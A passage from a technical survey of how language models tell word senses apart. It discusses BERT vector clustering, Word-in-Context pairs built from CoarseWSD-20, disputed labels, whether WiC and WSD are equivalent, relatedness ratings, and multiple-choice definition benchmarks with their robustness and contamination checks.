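A stricter comparison changes only the target word in both sentences, so that the correct answer changes too. The engine and ball pair is "different" with "kill" and "same" with "hit". A system that uses only the context must give the same answer to both versions, so it gets exactly one of them right. If every item in a dataset had such a counterpart, this system would score 50%, and a higher score would require combining the word with its context.

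### Spelling can outweigh sense

Hiding the target word tests whether a score depends on that word at all. A vector that reflects the word may still reflect something other than its sense. In *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021) grouped BERT's vectors for English and German words in sentences from two historical periods. The correct groups came from human judgments of how closely the uses were related.

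They compared groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. In BERT's first layer, the English clusters matched the spelling of the target word almost perfectly, with an index of 0.907. Singular uses went into one cluster and plural uses into another. The effect was weaker in the last layer but still much stronger than the match with sense:

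| Last layer of BERT | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters and human sense groups | 0.116 | 0.119 |
| Clusters and spelling of the target word | 0.389 | 0.439 |
| Human sense groups and spelling | 0.017 | 0.036 |

The bottom row rules out the explanation that different senses happened to take different word forms. In an odd-one-out question with one plural and three singulars, a model could pick the plural by its form alone. The Chinese questions mostly avoid this problem because Chinese nouns and verbs don't inflect as English ones do.

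The clusters also reflected the period a sentence came from. In German, the index for the match between clusters and periods was 0.110, nearly as high as for the match between clusters and senses. Whether the word came near the beginning or end of its sentence made almost no difference.

### First sentence or second

Position can also matter when BERT takes two sentences as one input, because it adds one learned vector to every token of the first sentence and a different one to every token of the second. Each layer adds to what it receives instead of replacing it, so part of this added vector remains in the output. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019) argue in *What do you mean, BERT?* that this systematically shifts a word's vector depending on which sentence it is in.

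To test this, they fed BERT-large pairs of consecutive sentences from books. For each word, they measured how far its first-sentence vectors lay from their own average and from the average of its second-sentence vectors, then did the same for its second-sentence vectors. The vectors were closer to their own average, with a standardized difference of about 0.53, usually considered a medium effect.

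This result is less telling than it looks. For any set of *n* vectors **v** with average **m**, and any other point **r**,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum\|\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{r}\|^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum\|\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{m}\|^2+\|\mathbf{m}-\mathbf{r}\|^2$$

The last term can't be negative, so a set of vectors is never closer to another set's average than to its own. Splitting a word's uses at random would therefore also produce a difference, especially for rare words. Mickus and colleagues did find smaller differences for frequent words. Comparing their result with a random split would have shown how much of the 0.53 was due to position.

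Their other test matters more in practice. They summed the vectors in each sentence and compared the cosine between two sentences' sums with human ratings of how related the sentences were. Feeding the sentences in separately instead of together raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.48 on one dataset and from 0.37 to 0.59 on another. But separate inputs also stop each sentence from influencing the other's vectors, so the sentence markers may not account for the whole gain.

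For WiC, the simple precaution is to process the two sentences separately before comparing vectors. Removing explicit position markers would not be enough for every model. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports that in small decoder-only models without such markers, vectors at nearby positions still tended to have higher cosine similarity.

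### Dictionary forms and substitutes

Laicher and colleagues tried to remove the spelling effect by replacing only the target word in each sentence with its dictionary form, so that "planes" became "plane". In the last layer, the match between clusters and spelling fell from 0.389 to 0.077 in English and from 0.439 to 0.150 in German. The match with sense rose only to about 0.16 in both languages.

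Their main task was to estimate how much a word's meaning had changed between the periods, and the benefit there depended on the language. They measured the cosine distance between a word's average vectors for the two periods and correlated it with the human judgments. With dictionary forms, the last-layer correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.76 in German and from 0.13 to 0.29 in Swedish, but stayed at about 0.33 in English. Converting every word in the sentence was riskier. On another distance measure, it cut the Swedish correlation from 0.53 to 0.21, perhaps because BERT had learned from ordinary sentences rather than strings of dictionary forms.

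Replacing the target word with its dictionary form may help less when a model has been trained to compare meanings. Lautenschlager, Hengchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Non-recorded Word Senses in English and Swedish*, used XL-LEXEME, which was trained on WiC pairs, to find word uses whose meanings were missing from a dictionary. The replacement brought no consistent gain in English and slightly lowered most scores in Swedish. Training on WiC may already have taught the model to disregard inflection, though they didn't test that explanation.

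Masking the target word removes its spelling. One can then represent each use by the words a model predicts for the blank, so a riverside "bank" might become a list containing "shore" and "edge". *DHPLT* (2026), a multilingual resource for studying changes in meaning, provides the 15 most likely substitutes for each of 100 sampled uses of a word. This is a sensible way to group uses by meaning, but it may not test whether a model combines a word with its context, because the word may play no part in the result.

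### Current language models

Nobody appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' full design on language models from 2025 and 2026. The nearest recent studies vary the context but leave the target word visible. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) examined "may" and "must", which can express permission or obligation ("you may leave") or a judgment of what is likely ("it may rain"). Extra conversational context substantially helped the larger models. Without helpful context, they tended to choose each word's more common sense, so they could get some answers right from frequency alone.

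*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) measured how far a sentence moves a model away from the sense it prefers when it sees only the word. Given only "run", the model assigned 93% of the probability to moving fast on foot, leaving little for managing a business or a short trip. Sentences written to evoke a particular sense significantly shifted the model toward it for 92.25% of the 400 senses tested. This comparison is close to a word-only baseline, but it doesn't measure how well the sentences would have done without the word.

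Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) report in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* that the best model, given full sentences, chose the correct WordNet sense 95.6% of the time on labels that lexicographers had corrected. The models picked from a list of the word's senses, so if the word were masked in the sentence, they could still infer much about it from the list, as in the WSD task above. Masking would be a more informative control if the model had to search a much larger set of senses. Zhou and colleagues also showed their models whole sentences in every WiC condition.

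Llama and similar models also lack the mask token that BERT was trained to fill. *Word Form Matters* (2025), a study of how Llama models process scrambled words, replaced context words with underscores to hide them. One could hide a target word the same way and ask a prompted model whether the missing word means the same in both sentences, but a drop in accuracy might partly reflect the unfamiliar input. Swapping in a different real word, as with "kill" and "hit", avoids this problem because the sentences remain complete.

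## How finely senses are divided: a disambiguation corpus converted into pairs

A Word-in-Context question doesn't list the target word's senses, so a model has to guess how finely the dataset divides them. A tennis club and a club that votes to raise its fees might count as one sense of "club" or two. Zhou and colleagues asked how much of the task's difficulty comes from this guess and how much from comparing two sentences. To find out, they needed words whose senses are easy to tell apart, which they took from CoarseWSD-20, an existing word-sense disambiguation corpus.

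### Twenty nouns labelled by Wikipedia links

*Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2020) introduced CoarseWSD-20 to test BERT on sense distinctions that people find easy. The dataset's labels came from Wikipedia links. When an editor links "crane" to the page about the bird, the link shows the word's sense in that sentence.

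Two experts chose 20 nouns with 53 senses in total and left out senses that people would struggle to distinguish. "Bank" has only two senses here, the financial institution and the riverside, compared with ten in WordNet. "Mole" has five, including the animal, the spy and the sauce. As a check, four people labelled 50 test sentences for each word, and their accuracy averaged about 98%. Accuracy was lowest for "club", at 86%. In one of its sentences, "she was discovered in a club by the record producer peter harris", "club" could mean a nightclub or an association.

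Loureiro and colleagues used BERT in two ways. One, the nearest-neighbour method, averages the vectors of a word's labelled uses in each sense, then gives a new use the sense whose average has the highest cosine similarity to its vector. The other fine-tunes a separate copy of BERT for each word.

Accuracy can hide failures on rare senses. A model that always answered "baseball player" would be right on 99.5% of the test sentences for "pitcher". Loureiro and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which averages the F-scores for a word's senses, giving each sense equal weight.

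| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common sense | 66.5 | 33.2 |
| Classifier on averaged static vectors | 93.8 | 84.9 |
| BERT-large, nearest neighbour | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 97.5 | 95.1 |

The second row uses fastText, which has one static vector per word, and averages the vectors over the whole sentence. It scores 93.8%, so the topic of a sentence is usually enough to identify such coarse senses, as with Schütze's pseudo-words. BERT's advantage is mainly on the rare senses.

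The nearest-neighbour method also needed very little data. With 1% of the training sentences, its F-score on each word's rarest sense averaged 91.6, compared with 52.1 for the fine-tuned model. When every sense had the same number of examples, three per sense were enough for a competitive result, and more examples improved it little.

Loureiro and colleagues also measured how strongly each method is drawn to one sense at the expense of the others. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of test uses of sense *i* that a method labels as sense *j*, and $N_i$ is the number of test uses of sense *i*, the bias is

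$$B=\max_j\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{n_{ij}}{N_i}$$

With one training example per sense, *B* averaged 0.232 for fine-tuning and 0.137 for the nearest-neighbour method. With three examples the averages were 0.111 and 0.078, and with ten the two methods were almost equal. A high *B* doesn't always mean that a model is biased towards the more frequent sense. In three fine-tuning runs with one example per sense, BERT mislabelled 1%, 60% and 70% of the financial uses of "bank" as the riverside sense, so the outcome depended heavily on chance.

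### From single sentences to pairs

Zhou and colleagues paired consecutive CoarseWSD-20 sentences that contained the same word, and labelled a pair "same" if the word had the same sense in both. This gave 2,798 pairs, half of them "same". Three of the 20 words, "java", "bass" and "apple", supply 63% of the pairs, while "digit" supplies ten. The published accuracies are averages over the 20 words, so one "digit" pair counts as much as 82 "java" pairs.

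Their other dataset is the 1,185 pairs of WordNet examples described earlier, which involve much finer distinctions. "Room for improvement" and "room to pass" count as different senses. The new pairs replace the original WiC pairs, on which having memorised the examples could help a lot. Hauer and Kondrak (2021) got 76.1% of WiC's test pairs right in *WiC = TSV = WSD* just by looking up the sentences in WordNet and guessing when that failed.

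The six open models answered with and without a list of the word's possible senses, and with and without written reasoning before the answer. These are the average accuracies:

| | Sentences only | Reasoning | List of senses | List and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse pairs | 74.9 | 78.5 | 81.0 | 84.9 |
| Fine pairs | 67.7 | 66.8 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| Choosing the sense in one sentence (coarse) | – | – | 86.3 | 92.7 |

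Because these are older models, the differences between conditions matter more here than the absolute scores.

The list of senses raised accuracy on both kinds of pair. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their view that WiC is hard partly because it doesn't specify how finely to divide meanings. But they acknowledge that the list also supplies the word's possible meanings, which would help even if the task already specified how fine the distinctions should be. One way to separate the two effects would be to specify how broad the senses are without defining them.

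The models' bias towards "different" suggests that the missing list is only part of the problem. On the coarse pairs, the list lowered the share of "different" answers from 69.1% to 65.7%, and adding reasoning lowered it to 60.8%, still above the correct 50%. If the models had answered "different" too often only because they didn't know the boundaries between senses, the list should have removed most of the bias.

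### Why pairs are harder than single sentences

With the same list of senses and written reasoning, the models chose the right sense for a word in a single sentence 92.7% of the time but judged only 84.9% of the pairs correctly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that comparing two uses adds a difficulty of its own. But some drop is inevitable, because a pair gives the models two chances to choose the wrong sense.

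Suppose a word has two senses and the model chooses correctly with probability *p*, independently in each sentence. Its answer for the pair is right if both choices are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

For *p* = 0.927 this is about 0.865. Accuracy is slightly higher for words with more senses, because a single error is less likely to pick the sense used in the other sentence and so make two different senses look the same. For the mix of words in CoarseWSD-20, the expected accuracy is about 88% if errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong senses.

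Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that tests this. The model chose a sense for each sentence separately, and a program then checked whether the two choices matched. These are the results with reasoning:

| Model | One sentence | Pair, judged directly | Pair, from two separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 95.2 | 96.1 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.0 | 95.3 | 93.5 |
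| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 93.7 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 91.4 | 84.2 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.1 | 83.5 | 85.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.2 | 61.5 | 82.3 |
| Average | 92.7 | 84.9 | 89.1 |

The average of 89.1% for two separate choices is close to the 88% that the calculation predicts. The comparison itself accounts for the remaining four points or so, mostly because of Mistral 7B. Without that model, the last two columns average 89.6% and 90.5%. Comparing two uses therefore added little difficulty for the other five models once they had a list of senses.

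### When annotators side with the model

Some of the remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the labels. Zhou and colleagues sampled 120 wrong answers on the coarse pairs and 140 on the fine pairs, all with written reasoning. Annotators judged each pair themselves before reading the model's response and deciding what, if anything, had gone wrong.

| Annotators' judgment | Coarse pairs | Fine pairs |
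|---|---|---|
| The model was right | 39 | 76 |
| It misunderstood the word in at least one sentence | 54 | 19 |
| It understood both uses but gave the wrong answer | 21 | 33 |
| Other or undecided | 6 | 12 |

For the fine pairs, annotators agreed with the model on more than half of its supposed errors. When they thought a model had drawn the boundary in the wrong place, they usually thought it had divided the senses too finely. They marked 32 cases as too fine and none as too broad among the coarse pairs, and 31 as too fine and 14 as too broad among the fine pairs.

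Adding these disputed cases back to the models' scores would overstate their accuracy, because nobody rechecked the pairs on which the model and the label agreed, and both may be wrong in some of those. With reasoning, accuracy on the fine pairs averaged about 69%. Counting the model as right in 54% of the remaining 31% would raise that to about 86%.

A rough correction is possible if the model's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels. The model and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

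$$ae=0.31\times 0.54,\qquad (1-a)(1-e)=0.31\times 0.46$$

In the solution where the model is usually right, *a* ≈ 0.82 and *e* ≈ 0.20. On these assumptions, about a fifth of the labels are wrong, and a model that always agreed with the annotators would score about 80%. Llama 3 70B scored 80.4% on these pairs when it had the list of senses and gave no reasoning. To score much higher, a model would have to reproduce WordNet's boundaries even where people reject them.

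The estimate depends on the annotators' judgments. A single annotator handled 100 of the 140 fine cases and 80 of the 120 coarse ones. The annotators also read the model's explanation before deciding whether it was right, and a fluent explanation may have persuaded some of them. Even so, accuracy on such pairs measures both whether a model understands the sentences and whether it divides senses the way the dataset does. Similar disputes arise when models choose among definitions. Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, notes that many of the GPT-4o choices marked wrong weren't serious mistakes.

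### Are the two tasks equivalent?

The title of Zhou and colleagues' paper, *WiC is Not WSD*, appears to contradict Hauer and Kondrak, who argue that the two tasks are equivalent. Their argument also involves target sense verification (TSV), in which a system sees one sentence and one sense and decides whether the word has that sense. They show how a system that solves any one of the three tasks could solve the others:

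- **WiC using WSD:** find the word's sense in each sentence and answer "same" if the two match.
- **WSD using TSV:** test each sense in the inventory in turn and choose the one that fits.
- **TSV using WiC:** find an example sentence that clearly uses the given sense, and ask whether the word means the same there as in the original sentence.

The argument depends on Hauer and Kondrak's sense-meaning hypothesis, that two uses of a word share a meaning exactly when both fall under one sense in the inventory (here, WordNet). The argument also requires each use to have exactly one sense and a clear example sentence to exist for every sense.

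They tested the hypothesis in both directions. First, they ran ESCHER, a disambiguation system, on 975 English pairs from MCL-WiC, whose labels don't come from WordNet. They used a calculation like the one above to predict, from ESCHER's accuracy on single sentences, that it would get 77.9% of the pairs right. It got 78.5%. If the annotators' boundaries had differed greatly from WordNet's, the score should have been lower than predicted. But ESCHER may well make the same mistake in both sentences of a pair more often than the calculation assumes, which would raise its score on "same" pairs and could hide some disagreement about boundaries.

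The evidence in the other direction is weaker. LIORI, a system trained on WiC pairs, had to compare a sentence with an artificial example for each of the word's senses, such as "'bank' in this context means" followed by a definition. Hauer and Kondrak took the sense with the highest score and were right 47.9% of the time. They had expected only 34%, the probability of getting every comparison right when each is right 88% of the time and a word has 8.5 senses on average. But the highest-scoring sense can be correct even when some comparisons are wrong. LIORI accepted exactly one sense in only 48 of 455 cases, and that sense was correct in 38. It therefore got every comparison right in only 8% of cases, well below the expected 34%. The artificial examples may explain this, since they look unlike the sentences LIORI was trained on.

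Hauer and Kondrak also labelled 60 random MCL-WiC pairs with WordNet senses, and their labels matched the official answers for 55. They attribute the five mismatches to errors in the data or in WordNet. In one, an election "campaign" and a "campaign" that changed people's behaviour are officially marked as the same sense. Hauer and Kondrak call this a labelling error because the Oxford English Dictionary separates the two senses. But if researchers always side with a dictionary over the annotators in such cases, disagreements about how finely to divide meanings can never count against the hypothesis.

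The two papers are compatible. The equivalence holds for ideal systems that use the same sense boundaries, but an ordinary WiC prompt doesn't tell the model what those boundaries are, so a model could understand every sentence and still get many pairs wrong. When Zhou and colleagues supplied the senses and compared the model's two separate choices, accuracy on pairs was about what accuracy on single sentences would predict, as Hauer and Kondrak's argument implies.

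Training on one task also helps with the other. Mujko and Schlechtweg (2026), in *Insights from Transfer Learning Experiments with Word-in-Context and Word Sense Disambiguation Models*, trained the multilingual model XLM-R to give similar vectors to texts that express the same sense. For WiC it compares two sentences using a cosine threshold, and for WSD it picks the definition closest to the sentence. These are the accuracies with the original WiC dataset:

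| Training data | WiC | WSD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 30.9 |
| About 5,400 WiC pairs | 68.1 | 47.5 |
| WiC pairs and a similar number of WSD pairs | 69.5 | 55.2 |
| WiC pairs and about 200,000 WSD pairs | 71.4 | 66.5 |
| About 200,000 WSD pairs | 69.3 | 67.0 |

The model trained only on WSD did about as well on WiC as the one trained on WiC itself. Transfer from WiC to WSD was weaker, though accuracy was still well above the 26.2% expected from guessing. Mujko and Schlechtweg suggest that a model learns more from definitions than from pairs of sentences. But the WSD training set was almost 40 times larger, which could explain the difference. It would be fairer to train a model on only 5,400 WSD pairs and test it on WiC.

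### Do senses have boundaries at all?

All these tests assume that a word has a definite set of senses. Kilgarriff (1997), in *I don't believe in word senses*, rejects that assumption. On this view, the basic facts are the recorded uses of a word. Lexicographers group those uses into senses, and both the right grouping and the number of senses depend on what the groups are for.

WordNet has two senses of "star" for a celestial body, which differ in whether the star is visible from Earth at night. Loureiro and colleagues point out that Spanish uses *estrella* for both, so the distinction is useless to a program that translates into Spanish. Other programs might need a distinction that dictionaries leave out. When Loureiro and colleagues plotted BERT's vectors for "spring", uses that referred to the spring of a particular year formed their own group within the season sense, which might be useful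 for extracting dates.

Hauer and Kondrak defend the idea that each use of a word has one sense by noting that 99.7% of the labelled words in SemCor have a single label. This is weak evidence, because SemCor's annotators chose from a list of senses and would tend to pick one even if several fitted.

Almost any purpose would require separating the riverside sense of "bank" from the financial one, so Kilgarriff's argument doesn't make every distinction arbitrary. It is a bigger problem for "campaign" and "club", where the answer depends on how finely someone chose to divide the uses. The models' disputed errors often depend on that choice.

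One response is to ask people for ratings instead of a single choice. In 2009, Katrin Erk and colleagues asked annotators to rate how well each dictionary sense fitted a use, and how similar two uses were. Yadav and Schlechtweg (2025) treated WiC in a similar way in *XL-DURel*, and found that training a model on graded judgments of word pairs also improved its answers to the yes-or-no version. Another option is to predict the disagreement between annotators, as in the competition that *Funzac at CoMeDi Shared Task* (2025) describes.

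### Rating how related two uses are

Trott and Bergen (2021), in *RAW-C*, replaced right and wrong answers with ratings of relatedness. They wrote four short sentences for each of 112 ambiguous words, two for each of two meanings. The sentences for a word usually differ by only one other word:

- "He saw a fruit bat."
- "He saw a furry bat."
- "He saw a wooden bat."
- "He saw a baseball bat."

The four sentences make six pairs, so the dataset has 672 pairs. Changing only one word removes most differences in sentence length, grammar and position, but that word still provides a clue. In the "bat" sentences, the changed word comes before the target word, so a decoder-only model could use it too.

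Seventy-seven people, mostly students, rated how related the two uses in a pair were, from 0 ("totally unrelated") to 4 ("same meaning"). Each person saw only one pair for each word. Dictionaries determined which pairs shared a sense, and whether two different senses were homonyms or related meanings of one word.

| Kind of pair | Median rating |
|---|---|
| Same sense | 4 |
| Different but related senses, such as "marinated lamb" and "baby lamb" | 2 |
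| Homonyms, such as "fruit bat" and "wooden bat" | 0 |

The ratings for related senses varied widely. People rated the two uses of "lamb" as close in meaning, but "hostile atmosphere" and "gaseous atmosphere" as much less close. A yes-or-no test would label both pairs "different" and penalise a model equally for confusing either.

Trott and Bergen then compared the ratings with the cosine distances between a model's vectors for the target word. The rank correlation was −0.58 for BERT and −0.53 for ELMo. Both are negative because the vectors for more closely related uses should be closer together. On average, one person's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the mean of everyone else's, so both models' distances matched the shared pattern of ratings much less closely than a typical person's ratings did.

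Both models placed uses with the same sense significantly closer together than uses with different senses. But they didn't reliably place related senses closer together than homonyms, a distinction people made clearly. Together, the two models' distances explained 37% of the variation in the average ratings. The dictionary categories alone explained 66%, and adding the distances raised this to 71%, so the distances carry some information about finer differences in meaning.

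Predictions based on the distances also underestimated how related people found uses with the same sense, and overestimated how related they found homonyms. Trott and Bergen suggest that people have rough categories of meaning, which make uses seem more related within a sense and less related across senses. That may be right, but the regression would produce a similar pattern anyway. When a measure only partly predicts ratings, regression pulls its predictions towards the average, so they tend to be too low for the highest-rated group and too high for the lowest-rated one.

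The ratings cluster by sense, but they fit neither a strict list of senses nor a smooth continuum. They cluster partly because Trott and Bergen chose words with two fairly distinct meanings. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from a pair's average rating whether the dictionaries gave both uses the same sense. It was right for 87% of the pairs, while always answering "different" would have been right for 67%.

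## Choosing a definition: multiple-choice questions put to the model in words

Researchers can use multiple-choice questions to test word-sense discrimination in a language model that follows written instructions. Each question presents a sentence containing an ambiguous word, and the options are the word's dictionary definitions. Researchers don't need to see the model's vectors, so they can also test commercial models that only return text.

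### Turning a labelled corpus into an exam

Any corpus with sense labels can supply the questions. *Exploring the Word Sense Disambiguation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Basile, Siciliani and colleagues, 2025) builds them from XL-WSD, a collection of disambiguation tests in eighteen languages. For each labelled word, the right answer is the definition of the labelled sense, and the wrong answers are the definitions of the word's other senses.

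One English question of this kind asks which sense "art" has in a sentence that begins "The art of change-ringing is" (change-ringing is a way of ringing church bells). WordNet has four senses of the noun: works of art, the making of beautiful things, a skill learned by practice (the correct answer here), and the pictures in a printed publication.

The definitions come from BabelNet, and some of those in other languages are translations. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) criticises the benchmark for relying on such automatically produced material. If a translated definition is clumsy or wrong, a model can understand the sentence and still choose another option.

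Without further training, the language models did well but scored lower than specialised disambiguation systems. Basile and colleagues then fine-tuned a medium-sized open model on the task, and it beat both the specialised systems and the much larger untuned models. Navigli reports that its accuracy averaged 84.7% across languages and was about 86.5% in English.

These figures are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, the comparison with earlier systems includes words with only one listed sense, which every system gets right automatically. If such words made up a fifth of the total, 84.7% overall would mean about 81% on the words that require a choice. Second, fine-tuning also teaches a model how the inventory divides words into senses and which senses are most common in its labels, as happened when XLM-R was trained on pairs from the German Wiktionary. The tuned model may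 therefore understand the sentences no better than before.

### Language models against specialised systems

Meconi and colleagues tested 16 language models in English, with WordNet's definitions as the options. Each model had to write out the definition it chose, and a program matched its answer to the option that shared the most words with it. When the researchers checked a large sample by hand, the program had identified the model's choice more than 99.9% of the time.

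They compared the models with systems trained on sense-labelled text, including ESCHER and the newer ConSeC. These are F1 scores, which here are close to the percentage of right answers:

| | Main test (4,917 questions) | 42 subject areas (370) | Hard questions (476) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common sense | 65.2 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.3 | 24.3 | 13.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.9 | 70.0 | 43.7 |
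| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 71.3 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.9 | 74.6 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 76.8 | 45.6 |
| ESCHER | 81.6 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| ConSeC | 83.0 | 56.6 | 7.4 |

On the main test, GPT-4o and ConSeC are too close to separate statistically. Meconi and colleagues conclude from the other two columns that language models are more robust. Earlier researchers chose the hard questions because supervised systems got them all wrong, so those questions are poor evidence for this conclusion. ESCHER's score of zero follows from that choice, and any system with somewhat different weaknesses would beat it. On the 4,582 main-test questions outside the hard set, ConSeC scored 88.5 and GPT-4o scored 85.0. The questions from 42 subject areas are better evidence, and GPT-4o led ESCHER by 18 points on them.

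These models are from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones do much better, as the 95.6% that Philippov and colleagues reported shows.

A specialist annotator answered 400 of the main-test questions and got 91.25% right, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4o. Meconi and colleagues then separated GPT-4o's serious errors from borderline ones that depended on WordNet's fine distinctions. One borderline error was taking "men" to mean people in general in a sentence about five men and women ringing bells. A serious one was choosing the sense of jumping in surprise for "started" in a sentence about a stranger who "started to cross the street".

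Twenty-five of GPT-4o's 70 errors were serious, compared with two of the annotator's 35. Counting borderline errors as correct raises the annotator's accuracy to 99.5% and GPT-4o's to about 94%. So although most of GPT-4o's errors stem from WordNet's granularity, its gap with the annotator is mostly due to serious errors.

Rare senses caused many of the remaining failures. Navigli's survey describes a consistent tendency for language models to choose a word's more common meanings. This tendency also appears when the model isn't given a list of options. On DiBiMT, a hand-made translation test that targets ambiguous words, GPT-4 translated the word suitably in about 70% of cases on average, and in about 60% for some languages.

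### The first option is often right

WordNet usually lists a word's most common sense first. The options in Meconi and colleagues' sample question on "building" follow this order: a structure with a roof and walls, the act of constructing something, the construction business, and the people inside. The most common sense is right in about 65% of the main-test questions, so a model could get roughly that score by always choosing the first option, without reading the sentence.

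Meconi and colleagues repeated the test with the definitions in random order. The average score fell only from 76.5 to 74.7, and GPT-4o's from 82.3 to 81.3. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, dropped from 56.3 to 40.4, which means that much of its original score depended on the order of the definitions.

Shuffling the definitions removes the clue from their position, but a model can still gain an advantage by favoring common senses. For "building", it may choose the definition that means a structure, wherever it appears, because that is the usual sense. Drawing the tested senses at random, as Kober and colleagues did, would remove this advantage, and reporting macro-F1 would at least reveal it.

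The wording of the options also matters. *How Well Do Large Language Models Disambiguate Swedish Words?* (2024) tested ten language models with senses described either by definitions or by a few related words from a Swedish lexicon. For the "substance" sense of *ämne*, the related words included those for "metal" and "poison". All ten scored higher with definitions, so the low scores with related words partly reflect how hard the options were to interpret.

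### Measuring how stable the answers are

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RoDEval*, tested five models on five public disambiguation datasets while varying the format of the questions. They restricted the right definition to the first one, two, three or four positions, and they changed the capitalisation and punctuation. If $a_i$ is a model's accuracy in format *i*, $\bar a$ its average accuracy and *N* the number of formats, their robustness score is

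$$R=1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the accuracies. A model that scores 70%, 72%, 74% and 76% in four formats has a standard deviation of about 0.022 and a robustness of about 0.978.

The last column below comes from a stricter measure, the share of words for which the model answered every question correctly in every arrangement of the options:

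| Model | Robustness | F1 (%) | Words always right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.883 | 32.2 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.913 | 58.9 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.967 | 73.3 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.975 | 71.7 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.974 | 70.9 | 58.2 |

The robustness scores look high partly because of the scale. Accuracies between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so even the least stable model would score 0.5. Llama 2's score of 0.883 means its accuracy typically varied by almost 12 percentage points.

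A more serious weakness is that the formula uses only overall accuracy. If a model gets half the questions right in one order and the other half right in another, its accuracy is 50% both times and its robustness is a perfect 1, even though its result changed on every question. Counting how often the answer to the same question changes would measure stability more directly.

The effect of typography was inconsistent. Putting the prompt in lowercase cut GPT-4o's score on the Senseval-2 dataset from 75.7 to 69.8, but raised DeepSeek-V3's from 74.1 to 76.5. A gap of two or three points between models on one version of a prompt is therefore weak evidence that one is better at disambiguation. Meconi and colleagues found a similar spread when they tried 20 differently worded prompts, with the best and worst differing by about five points on average.

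Zhang and colleagues also found that most models chose the first two options too often and were less likely to choose the right definition when it came later. But the right definition can come tenth only if the word has at least ten senses, and such words are harder wherever the answer is placed. The fall in accuracy at later positions therefore reflects both the order of the options and the difficulty of the words. Moving the right definition within the same question separates these two effects. In one of their examples, the model chose the right definition of "research" when it was fourth but missed it when it was second.

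### Does a wrong answer mean a missing sense?

Zhang and colleagues use the last column of the table to argue that the models haven't learned all the senses of many words. GPT-4o, for instance, answered consistently for only 56.4% of the words.

A measure this strict inevitably gives lower scores than ordinary accuracy. Suppose a word appears in two questions, each with four arrangements, and a model has a 95% chance of answering each of the eight correctly. If its errors are independent, it gets all eight right with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Real errors are probably not independent, since a model that gets a question wrong in one order will often get it wrong in another. This correlation makes the drop smaller.

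The datasets also contain too few uses of each word to show whether a model knows all its senses. In the analysis of DeepSeek-V3's errors, the words it handled well had about six possible senses but appeared only 1.87 times on average, and those it handled badly had about eight but appeared only 1.31 times. Most of those senses were therefore never the right answer. Testing whether a model knows every sense of "art" would require at least one question for each.

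Zhang and colleagues also asked the models in advance whether they could determine the right sense. On the SemEval-2007 dataset, GPT-4o answered yes for 90% of the questions. It was right on 70.2% of those and on 69.9% of all the questions, so its "yes" was almost uninformative. DeepSeek-V3 answered yes for 55% and was right on 74.6% of those, compared with 66.4% overall.

Some of their other confidence figures can't be correct. On SemEval-2015, GPT-4o reportedly answered yes for 89.6% of the questions and was right on 66.9% of those, or about 60% of all questions. Even if it got all the others right, its overall accuracy would be about 70%, but the published figure is 81.6%. The claim that the best models are wrong on up to 30% of their confident answers comes from the same table, so the exact error rate is uncertain.

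### Memorised questions

The standard disambiguation datasets have been public for years, so a language model may have seen both the sentences and their labels during training. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by giving each model part of an item and asking it to write the rest, both with and without the name of the dataset. If naming the dataset made the continuation much closer to the original, the model had probably memorised the item. They found almost no exact matches and concluded that the risk was very low.

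This check can miss a lot, because a model may have learned which sense goes with a sentence even if it fails to recite the sentence. GPT-4o also refused most of the requests that named the dataset, so the comparison provides little evidence about that model.

Meconi and colleagues used a stronger test for memorised labels. They took 1,000 sentences from recent news, had an expert label 5,549 words in them, and kept the labels private. GPT-4o scored 82.3 on the main public test and 84.3 on the new one, while ConSeC scored 83.0 and 82.2. ConSeC's scores suggest that the two tests are about equally hard. If memorised labels had accounted for much of GPT-4o's public score, it should have fallen further behind ConSeC on the new test, but it moved ahead. GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the news stories, but it can't have included the new labels.

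### Letting the model write the definition

Multiple-choice results depend on how the inventory divides a word's senses, so Meconi and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to write about a word's meaning without a list of options. An expert reviewed the results for 400 items from the main test and judged that GPT-4o had understood the sense in about 90% of cases when it wrote dictionary-style definitions and 96% when it wrote free explanations. When asked for three new sentences using the word in the same sense, GPT-4o succeeded in about 93% of cases, but in a third of all cases at least one sentence closely copied the pattern of the original.

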